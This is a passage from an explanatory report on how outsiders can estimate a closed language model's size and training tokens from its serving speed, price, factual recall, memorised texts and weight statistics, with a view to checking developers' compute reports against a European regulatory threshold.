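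Speculative decoding also makes a large model look smaller than it is. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. When several guesses are right, the provider gets several tokens from one reading of the large model's parameters, so the output is faster than the model's size would suggest. The number of correct guesses depends on the text, so the speed can vary with the kind of question.

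Because the arithmetic is so much faster than the reading, a provider can process many users' requests together in a batch and read the parameters once for all of them. On an H100, the two terms in Erdil's formula become equal at about 300 requests. Up to that point, a larger batch makes each token cheaper without making it slower. In practice, chips also have to send data to each other, which pushes providers who want speed towards smaller batches.

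For a mixture of experts, batch size also changes which parameters the speed depends on. A single request to Kimi K2 uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, but other requests in the batch use other experts, and the chips have to read those too. If requests spread evenly over the experts, as Erdil's formula assumes, a batch of 32 would use about half of them and a batch of 100 about 88 per cent. The parameters read for each step would rise from about 32 billion for one request to about 900 billion for 100. The speed therefore reflects active parameters when the service is nearly idle and something close to the total when it is busy, and an outsider can't see the batch size.

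### Sizes estimated from speed

Providers also spread larger models over more chips, so speed falls less steeply with size than the one-chip formula suggests. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count for dense models served as fast as possible. Google's PaLM models fit it closely, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, the rule gives 135 for a model of 70 billion parameters and 56 for one of 405 billion. Erdil found both consistent with the speeds that the leading providers achieved.

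Using the rule in reverse to estimate size means squaring the speed, which also squares the error. A provider that runs its service at half the best possible speed will appear to have a model four times its real size. By this rule, the two versions of the example model would run at about 113 and 96 tokens per second. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that this gap would be hard to detect. It compared companies that host the same open models and found that their speeds varied widely even where their prices were close.

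High speed is better evidence about model size than low speed, because a very large model is hard to run fast, while a small model can be slow for many reasons, such as old chips or a decision to save money. Erdil calculates that GPT-4, with the architecture described in an outside report, could reach at most 56 tokens per second on H100s with standard methods, compared with 234 for Llama 3 70B. A fast service therefore gives some support to a developer's claim that its model is small, unless the provider uses speculative decoding or special hardware such as Groq's chips. A slow service is little evidence that a developer has understated its model's size.

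The best-known estimate of this kind, in Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), combines speed with price. It starts from GPT-4, which the article puts at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI withheld the size when it released the model. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to estimate the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips. A version an eighth of GPT-4's size seemed to match GPT-4o's speed and price, which gave about 200 billion total parameters for GPT-4o. Erdil estimated about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at 60 tokens per second and cost $15.

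Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from how many obscure facts a model remembers, and it gave 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 3.6 times as many. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found flaws in that method. At least one of the two estimates must be far from the true size.

Developers rarely disclose figures that could settle such disagreements. In November 2025 the chief executive of xAI said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), an analyst's newsletter, calls the Grok models the first major frontier models whose sizes became public in detail. But this figure doesn't separate active from total parameters, so on its own it is a poor test of an estimate based on speed. The evidence that speed tracks size still comes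 mainly from models like Llama and PaLM, whose sizes were public from the start.

### What the price adds

Price seems a more direct guide to active parameters, because each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, whatever the batch size. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, and runs at full speed, a million tokens would cost at least 11 cents from the 100-billion-parameter model and at least 15 cents from one with 139 billion active parameters.

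Real prices are far above these minimums. The hosting company Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, more than ten times the arithmetic cost by the same calculation. Erdil estimates that Fireworks charges less than twice its chip costs, so most of the gap would come from serving the model quickly and from having too few requests to use the chips fully. The price is almost useless as an upper limit on size, because a provider charging $10 per million tokens could in principle cover the arithmetic cost of a model with 9 trillion active parameters.

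Developers that sell their own models have much more room to set prices. A forum post on LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, predicts a gross margin of 83 to 84 per cent for recent Claude Opus models, which would make the price about six times the cost. The post assumes 650 billion active parameters to calculate that margin, and estimating the size from the price would require assuming the margin instead. The post also considers a later Opus with only 400 billion active parameters. Its input tokens would cost Anthropic 1.6 times less to process and its output tokens 1.3 times less, while the listed price stayed the same.

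The comparison of hosted open models found no simple relation between price and total parameters, and models with similar active parameter counts can have different prices. Many hosts set their prices close to the developer's official one, so ten hosts with the same price aren't ten independent measurements. The analyst Alan D. Thompson uses price as only one input among several, because some labs charge little more than their costs and others add a large profit.

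### From size to compute

| Route | What it estimates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logits recovered with a bias setting (Carlini and colleagues) | Width only | Exact for five OpenAI models; at most 1 off for five of six open models |
| NightVision (Ellis and colleagues) | Width and depth, then the size of a dense model with those dimensions | 23 per cent on average for width; about 65 per cent for size, or 53 per cent if the width is known |
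| Speed and price compared with GPT-4 (Erdil) | Total parameters | "Easily" a factor of 2, by the author's own judgement |
| Price alone | Active parameters multiplied by an unknown markup | Not measured; a factor of 6 if the LessWrong post is right about margins |

The 6ND rule uses active parameters, but Erdil's figure for GPT-4o is a total, so estimating training compute from it also requires guessing what share of the parameters is active. This guess is unnecessary for a dense model, but any error in N produces a proportional error in compute. Even a factor of 2 is too imprecise to show which side of the European threshold the example model is on.

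A regulator able to demand the weights could count the parameters, but would still need to know that the public API serves the same model. Output probabilities are most useful for checking this. For a real model, the plane in the toy example becomes a d-dimensional space that is practically unique to the model's final table. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one saved version of a small Pythia model fitted that version's space and not those of the versions saved just before and after it. If the API's outputs fit the space computed from the weights the developer handed over, the final table is almost certainly the same, though changes elsewhere in the model would not show up. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since even slight fine-tuning can cause one. Mismatches seem to be common in commercial services. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues,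 who used a statistical test on the text alone and found that 11 of 31 APIs offering Llama models gave outputs distributed differently from those of Meta's own weights.

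## What does a model's memory for facts and texts reveal about its size?

A model can't work out the founding year of a small museum from other facts, so if it gives the right year, it must have stored that year in its parameters. Parameters can hold only a limited amount, so an outsider who measures how much a model remembers learns something about its size. This measurement works through any API that returns text and, unlike speed or price, doesn't depend on the provider's chips or profit margin.

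### How much a parameter can hold

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Storing a founding year that could be any of about 500 takes 9 bits, since 2^9 is 512. If the years follow no pattern, no storage method can do better on average. By contrast, a model that has learned a procedure for addition can add numbers it has never seen, so the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of sums. Better training can also fit such a skill into fewer parameters, which it can't do for a list of arbitrary facts.

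To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random, so they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possibilities and so held 16 bits, and all the details together held about 48 bits per person. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the example model of 100 billion parameters could store 200 billion bits, or 25 gigabytes.

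Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. A model's predictions can be used to compress text, because a string to which it assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to encode. The researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.9 to 4.2 across models of up to 7 million parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

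One of the two figures counts facts and the other counts exact strings. Even similar experiments can give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested another family of small transformers on random data and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. If an outsider somehow established that a model held 200 billion bits, the three figures would imply a size of 56 billion, 100 billion or 250 billion parameters.

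Two models of the same size may also remember very different amounts because their developers prepared the training data differently. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if the model saw each useful fact 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it saw each one 1,000 times. Marking the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

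### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, asks models of known and unknown size the same factual questions and compares their scores. This method avoids using the constant.

Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six models of increasing capability. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth includes one about when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (1810), and the seventh includes one about which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada). Most of the hard questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. A model's score is its percentage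 of correct answers in each tier, averaged over the tiers.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and the line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.91). To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves the equation for the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent:

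(0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700

That is 4.7 trillion parameters. Each percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16 per cent.

Li tested the line by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90 per cent interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, so the range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. The estimates vary widely for three dense models close in size to the running example. The line puts Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, at 26 billion, Mistral Large (123 billion) at 103 billion, and Cohere's Command A (111 billion) at 215 billion.

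The error may be larger for a model chosen at random, because Li excluded models from the calibration if they refused too many questions or if post-training seemed to have damaged their recall. Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scores like a model with 22 billion parameters.

Li's line gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, neither of which was used in the calibration. Their disclosed size is 3 trillion, so both estimates are well within the stated error. This is encouraging, but the two models are closely related and hardly count as independent tests.

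### Total parameters and stable recall

In mixture-of-experts models, recall correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones. Among 41 such models, total parameters account for 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 per cent. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

It also makes the estimate harder to use for checking compute, which depends on active parameters. Kimi K2 scores like a model with 682 billion parameters, which is a reasonable estimate of its 1.04 trillion total parameters but about 21 times its active count.

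Recall's relation to model size seems to have stayed stable, which gives it a clear advantage over ordinary benchmarks. Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of skill, and small models now do what only large ones could do a few years ago. Li found that open models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on the factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, the rate one proposed law gives for capabilities in general, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

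The data are consistent with a slow drift of up to 0.33 points a month, the top of the 95 per cent interval. At that rate, a calibration would overestimate the size of new models by a factor of about 1.8 after a year. The relation could also stop holding. A developer who sees little commercial value in the founding years of small towns could filter out much of the text that contains them, which would make the model look smaller than it is.

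### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper in April 2026 estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on social media. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

One was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at hard questions could score below zero on the hard tiers. The code raised those negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. This made little difference to models above 500 billion parameters, which averaged 0.57 with the adjustment and 0.51 without it, but it raised the average for models below 1 billion from about −0.39 to 0.05. Raising the small models' scores flattens the line, so a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

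The other problem was the questions, since Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. One question was which country contains Cape Simpson, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the researchers shared a name with another researcher who had a substantial number of citations.

With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. The fit to the open models was worse, and the error factor grew from 3 to 5.7, giving a range of roughly 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size. They took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to the analyst's choices.

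Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops 89 ambiguous questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero. This is the version that gives 4.7 trillion. It also reports what other scoring rules would have given:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero? | R² | 90 per cent error factor | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillions) |
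|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 points | Yes | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 points | No | 0.93 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 point | Yes | 0.93 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 point | No | 0.83 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | No | 0.72 | 9.9 | 0.97 |

The fourth row uses the first version's scoring rule but gives only half of the original 9.7 trillion, so some of the drop must come from other changes between the versions. The fit to known models gives some reason to prefer 4.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion, but it can't distinguish 3.0 trillion from 4.9 trillion. All these figures also rely on extending the line beyond most of the data, because the calibration has only two reference points at about a trillion parameters or more. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but scores like a model with 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and like one with 181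 billion when it doesn't.

Three of Li's claims held up in every test Sturgeon and Chan ran. Recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size, with a slope of about 0.15 in every reasonable subset of the models. Recall at a given size has not improved over time. Total parameters predict recall better than active ones, though the gap is smaller than it looks, partly because the active counts in the sample fall in a narrow range. When Sturgeon and Chan instead compared typical errors in the size estimates, the errors were only about 13 per cent larger for active parameters.

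The attempt to give a precise size for a particular closed model failed, though the revised estimates are less extreme. GPT-4o's score now converts to about 390 billion parameters, down from 720 billion in the first version. The new figure is about twice Erdil's estimate from speed and price.

### Refusals make models look smaller

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that guesses wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a catalogue entry for the test, also lists refusals as wrong. A cautious model therefore misses the points it would have gained by guessing at facts it half remembers.

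Refusals can greatly change a model's estimated size. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores like a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 like one of 538 billion and Opus 4.8 like one of 236 billion. Li found that the later models refuse to answer far more often, which seems a likelier explanation for the drop than Anthropic making each model smaller than the last. A penalty of 2 points for wrong answers raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

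In an earlier pair of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of the fifth-tier questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent. Their overall scores of 72.6 and 51.1 per cent convert to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that gap comes from lost knowledge rather than refusals, so Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

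This error is a problem for regulators because it makes a large model look smaller than it is. A developer could cause it deliberately by training the model to say "I don't know" to obscure questions, and most customers would see that as an improvement.

### Memory for famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests memory in a way that gives models less opportunity to refuse. The method uses 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost every developer's training data will contain. Each test gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens from the middle of a text, and the model must predict the next word. Larger models get more of these words right.

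Each model answers about 123,000 such prompts, which amount to a few million tokens of input, a tiny fraction of what NightVision needs. The result is a list of 444 accuracy figures, one for each text and fragment length, both as measured and after subtracting the model's accuracy on obscure texts. Nikolić reduces the list to a single index, z, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and fits

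parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

to 19 dense open models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size. That is much better than Li's result, though on fewer models and a narrower range of sizes. Some of the models are also close relatives. Both 405-billion-parameter models are versions of Hermes, so leaving one out still leaves the other in the calibration.

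A second test compares two models directly. If one does better than the other across the 37 texts more consistently than chance would explain, the test classifies it as larger. About 91 per cent of these classifications were correct for the dense models.

For a mixture of experts, or a closed model that might be one, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on the total parameter count. The bound is the higher of two numbers: half of the formula's estimate, and the size of the largest dense model that the target beats. Nikolić reports that the bound was valid for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested. It ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true total, so no fixed multiplier would turn it into an estimate.

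One of the 16 is doubtful. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and gives a bound of 151 billion. But the experts share some parameters, and Li lists Mixtral 8x22B, on which WizardLM-2 is based, at 141 billion. If Li's figure is right, the bound is about 7 per cent too high.

For closed models, the bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. These are compatible with Li's higher figures, but the underlying estimates can differ widely from Li's. The famous texts give an estimate of 21 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 mini, while its score on Li's questions converts to about 500 billion. The two methods also disagree on whether Claude Haiku grew between versions 3.5 and 4.5. The famous texts suggest that it roughly doubled, while Li's questions suggest that it shrank by almost two thirds, a result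 probably due to refusals.

Next-word accuracy can make a model look smaller than it is. Heavy fine-tuning on code can make a model forget literature, and a developer worried about copyright might train a model not to reproduce books. Nikolić also assumes that developers aren't trying to hide a model's size, which a regulator checking a compute report can't assume.

### Shared mistakes

Memory can also indicate whether one model inherited another's weights, which matters because the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce inherited weights. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. The rate was typically 30 to 55 per cent for versions known to share weights, while the median for models from different developers was zero.

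By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 descends from DeepSeek-V3, with a rate of 23 per cent, while GPT-5.1 looks like a separate training run from GPT-5. Each pair shares only 7 to 71 errors, so Li calls the individual results suggestive. Learning from another model's outputs, known as distillation, can also produce shared mistakes. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matches four models from other developers at rates of 36 to 50 per cent, and it can't have inherited the weights of all four. The test therefore can't reliably separate inherited weights from distillation, and the guidelines treat the two differently.

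### What a lower bound can refute

Suppose the developer in the running example offers its model only through an API and reports 100 billion dense parameters, when the real number is 139 billion. On Li's line, the expected score is 56.0 per cent for the reported size and 58.3 per cent for the real one. Scores for models of the same size often differ by several times this 2.3-point gap, so the score wouldn't expose the false report.

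The 90 per cent interval would exclude 100 billion parameters only if the model scored above 64 per cent, the typical score for a model with 320 billion parameters. A dense model of that size trained on 12 trillion tokens would have used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. So the test might catch a developer who had understated a dense model's size by a factor of 3 or more, but not one who had understated it by a factor of 1.4.

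Nikolić's formula is somewhat more precise, since an estimate above 200 billion would put the lower bound above 100 billion. The direct comparison could in principle be more precise still. If the model beat Mistral Large, which Nikolić lists at 124 billion parameters, the test would classify it as larger than reported. But the 91 per cent success rate is an average over all pairs, most of which differ in size by much more than 24 per cent, and mistakes are presumably most common among close pairs. A regulator could reasonably ask for the weights because of such a result, but shouldn't treat it as proof.

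Even a sound lower bound on size may not contradict the reported compute. If the example model turned out to hold at least 300 billion parameters, the description "100 billion, dense" would be false. But the developer could say that the model was a mixture of experts with 100 billion active parameters, which would still be consistent with the reported 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The bound of 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same limitation. If that model had 433 billion parameters in total and the same ratio of total to active parameters as Kimi K3 (56 to 1), about 8 billion would be active, and training it on 20 trillion tokens would take less than 10^24 FLOP.

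A low score is even weaker evidence against a claimed size, because refusals, filtered data or a short training run can all make a large model look small. Training length also limits what recall reveals about size, because how often each fact appears in training depends on the number of training tokens.

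## How many tokens was the model trained on?

The shape of a weight file does not depend on how many tokens the model was trained on. The example model was reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens, and 16.7 trillion would put it over the European threshold. To tell which figure is right, an outsider has to find traces of training length in the parameter values or reason from what other developers do.

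### Tokens processed and distinct text

Developers often report the size of their dataset, which leaves out repeats. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a formula that relates it to the number of tokens processed:

passes over the data = (tokens per text × texts per step × steps) / tokens in the dataset

D in the 6ND rule is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of tokens per step. The Pythia models, for example, trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion in total. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), that is just under one pass over the Pile, a public collection of text, but about 1.5 passes over the 207-billion-token version without duplicates. The training compute is the same in both cases because the model processes 300 billion tokens either way.

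The example developer could therefore truthfully report a dataset of 12 trillion tokens and still have crossed the threshold by training on that dataset 1.4 times. Synthetic text weakens the link further, because a developer can have a model rewrite the same documents many times. Each new version adds tokens to process but may add little information.

Repetition also affects what an outsider can infer from a model's loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a scaling law that treats tokens processed and distinct tokens separately. In its formula, a repeated token makes up for too little training just as well as a fresh one, but only distinct text reduces overfitting. Anyone who calculates the number of tokens from the loss and assumes that all the text was fresh will therefore tend to underestimate how many tokens a model was trained on if it repeated its data.

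### Damage from quantization

Quantizing a model rounds its parameters, which usually makes its predictions worse. Anyone with the weights can measure this damage by comparing held-out loss before and after rounding. Two 2024 studies found that the damage is greater in models trained for longer, so it may indicate the token count.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights. The damage from rounding grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter, and their formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in damage. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing the weights does more harm. They checked their scaling laws on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They emphasise the form of the relationship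 over the fitted numbers, which can change a lot with small differences in method.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, explicitly proposed using the damage to measure how fully a model has been trained. They took 20 saved versions of each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their fitted formula is

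increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × bits^5.50)

The two studies disagree about how to extrapolate to larger models. If a developer doubles both parameters and tokens, the damage stays about the same according to Kumar and colleagues but rises by 23 per cent according to this formula.

A more serious problem is that both studies may have measured the effect of a falling learning rate rather than of training length. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Under the traditional schedule it falls gradually throughout the run, so later versions of a model have seen more tokens and also have a lower learning rate. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) separated the two effects by studying models trained with a newer schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers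 it only at the end. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly flat over most of the next 10 trillion tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate fell.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The resulting models suffered similar damage, despite an eightfold difference in training length. With the traditional schedule, the damage grew with the number of tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had found. So the measurement may contain some information about training length, but an outsider would need the learning-rate schedule to extract it, and the weights don't record that either.

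Other ordinary choices change the damage from quantization. A higher peak learning rate reduced it with little effect on the loss of the unrounded model, and so did averaging the weights of several versions. In SmolLM3's later training, the damage fell during the stage that extended the model to longer texts, rose during the stage that added reasoning skills, and fell again during fine-tuning. A developer can also round the weights during training so that the model adapts to low precision. Customers want models that work well after quantization, so a developer has good commercial reasons to do things that would make a long training run look short.

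### Statistics of the weight matrices

Another approach is to look for signs of training in the weight matrices alone. For a matrix W, one calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values and measure how strongly W amplifies different inputs. In an untrained model the weights are random and the eigenvalues fall within a limited range. Training usually adds a long tail of much larger ones.

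Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory in which the tail of the eigenvalue distribution follows a power law, with the frequency of an eigenvalue λ proportional to λ^(−α). A layer with α between 2 and 6 counts as well trained, one above 6 as undertrained and one below 2 as overfitted. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) found that such statistics track the accuracy of published image models among models of the same family. If α fell steadily during training, it might indicate how long training lasted.

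The best recent evidence for a link with training comes from Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They calculated a related measure from the last layer of Pythia 1B and 12B at many points in training, and it followed the test loss closely, with correlations of 0.986 and 0.965. But each correlation is within a single training run, and an outsider usually has only the final weights. The evidence across models is much weaker. The measure's correlation with benchmark accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, and with so few models, correlations of that size could easily be chance. The measure also predicts quality rather than token count, and a developer can raise quality with more parameters or better data as well as with more tokens.

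In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue that even α's link with quality is spurious. They replaced individual layers of GPT-2 with random numbers, which often barely affected the model's performance but typically moved the layer's α far outside the range from 2 to 6. They also trained small image networks with α held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 throughout, and all three groups reached similar accuracy. They think trained models usually have α between 2 and 6 partly because developers start from similar random weights. This seems a strong objection to using α to measure training length, since the starting weights would affect α.

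Post-training may be less of an obstacle here than it is for quantization. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that α hardly changed between Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made by training Llama 3.1 further. But the paper used the pattern of α across layers to identify which models share an ancestor, and did not estimate token counts. It also describes layers with a high α as over-trained, which is the opposite of the usual reading and may be a mistake.

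### Facts, tokenizers and the mix of data

An outsider could estimate the number of training tokens from the rarest facts a model remembers, if they knew how common those facts were in the training text and how many repetitions the model needed to learn one. But the number of repetitions needed depends on the model's size, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* calibrates recall only against parameter count.

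Longer training also improves recall only slightly. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, showing each fact ten times as often doubled the information a model stored. On that basis, training the example model on 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion would increase the information it stores by about 10 per cent. If that had the same effect as 10 per cent more parameters, the model's score on Li's questions would rise by 0.7 percentage points, far less than the usual difference between models of the same size.

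Tokenizers and embedding tables are better evidence of which text a developer used than of how much. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one token covers an average of 10.3 bytes of Thai in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 2.9 bytes in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, another Chinese model. This suggests that Alibaba built its vocabulary from text with a larger share of Thai, but a developer could use the same vocabulary for a short training run or a long one.

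When a token appears in training, its row in the embedding table moves away from its starting values. Zhang, Tong and colleagues estimated how common tokens were from the lengths of their rows in four open models. In all four, the rows for 13 byte values that never occur in valid text had received essentially no training. For rare bytes that do occur, the estimates were within a factor of 4 of those from public text for Qwen3.8-27B and almost exact for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For the other two models, the estimates were 50 to 60 times too low, because the rows of very common tokens become shorter again.

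Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only a share of the data, not a count of tokens. A typical one of these bytes makes up about 19 of every million tokens, so it would appear 19 million times in a trillion-token run and 680 million times in a run of 36 trillion. Alibaba has not disclosed the training total for Qwen3.8, so to get a count for that model, the researchers had to use the 36 trillion reported for the earlier Qwen3.

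An outsider might in principle be able to estimate the length of training from the unused rows. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and a row that receives no other updates would shrink by an amount that depends on the number of steps and the learning rate. But to calculate the number of tokens from that shrinkage, the outsider would need to know the starting values, the strength of the decay, the learning-rate schedule and the number of tokens per step. The developer could also exempt the rows from decay or reset them, and MiniCPM5-2B's developer appears to have set that model's reserved rows to zero.

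Membership tests check whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring whether the model predicts it unexpectedly well. With a reliable test, an outsider could sample a public collection and estimate how much of it the developer used. This would give only a minimum for the amount of distinct text in the training data, because it would leave out private and synthetic data. The test also wouldn't show how many times the developer trained the model on the collection.

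### What other developers do

Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the 16.7 trillion that the example model would need to cross the threshold. A developer with similar resources could plainly reach that number. Bryant and Liu describe web text as running out even for the largest developers, which are starting to reuse it, but the supply limits training only if it is smaller than the amount needed. Repetition and synthetic text would also let a developer go further.

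Published token counts give a rough idea of what is normal. The Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives Llama 3 70B as an example. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues list token counts for several fully open models, and technical reports give others.

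| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | about 15.6 | 39 |
| The example model, as reported | 100 | 12 | 120 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 | 4 to 6 | 125 to 190 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 15 | 210 |
| A.X K2 | 33 | 8.5 | 260 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 480 |
| Apertus 8B | 8 | 15 | 1,900 |
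| SmolLM3 | 3 | 11 | 3,700 |

Excluding Chinchilla and the invented model, tokens per parameter vary almost a hundredfold, while total tokens vary only about fourfold. Meta trained each of its two models in the table on roughly 15 trillion tokens, although one is almost six times the size of the other. A developer's other recent models are therefore probably a better guide to a model's token count than the model's size.

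Training a model for longer can save a developer money on serving customers, because a smaller model trained on more tokens can match the quality of a larger one and costs less to run. Processing a token for a customer takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so once the example model has processed 36 trillion tokens for customers, serving it has used as much compute as training it. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train on 16.7 trillion tokens rather than 12 trillion, and the higher figure would not be surprising.

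### A range for the example model

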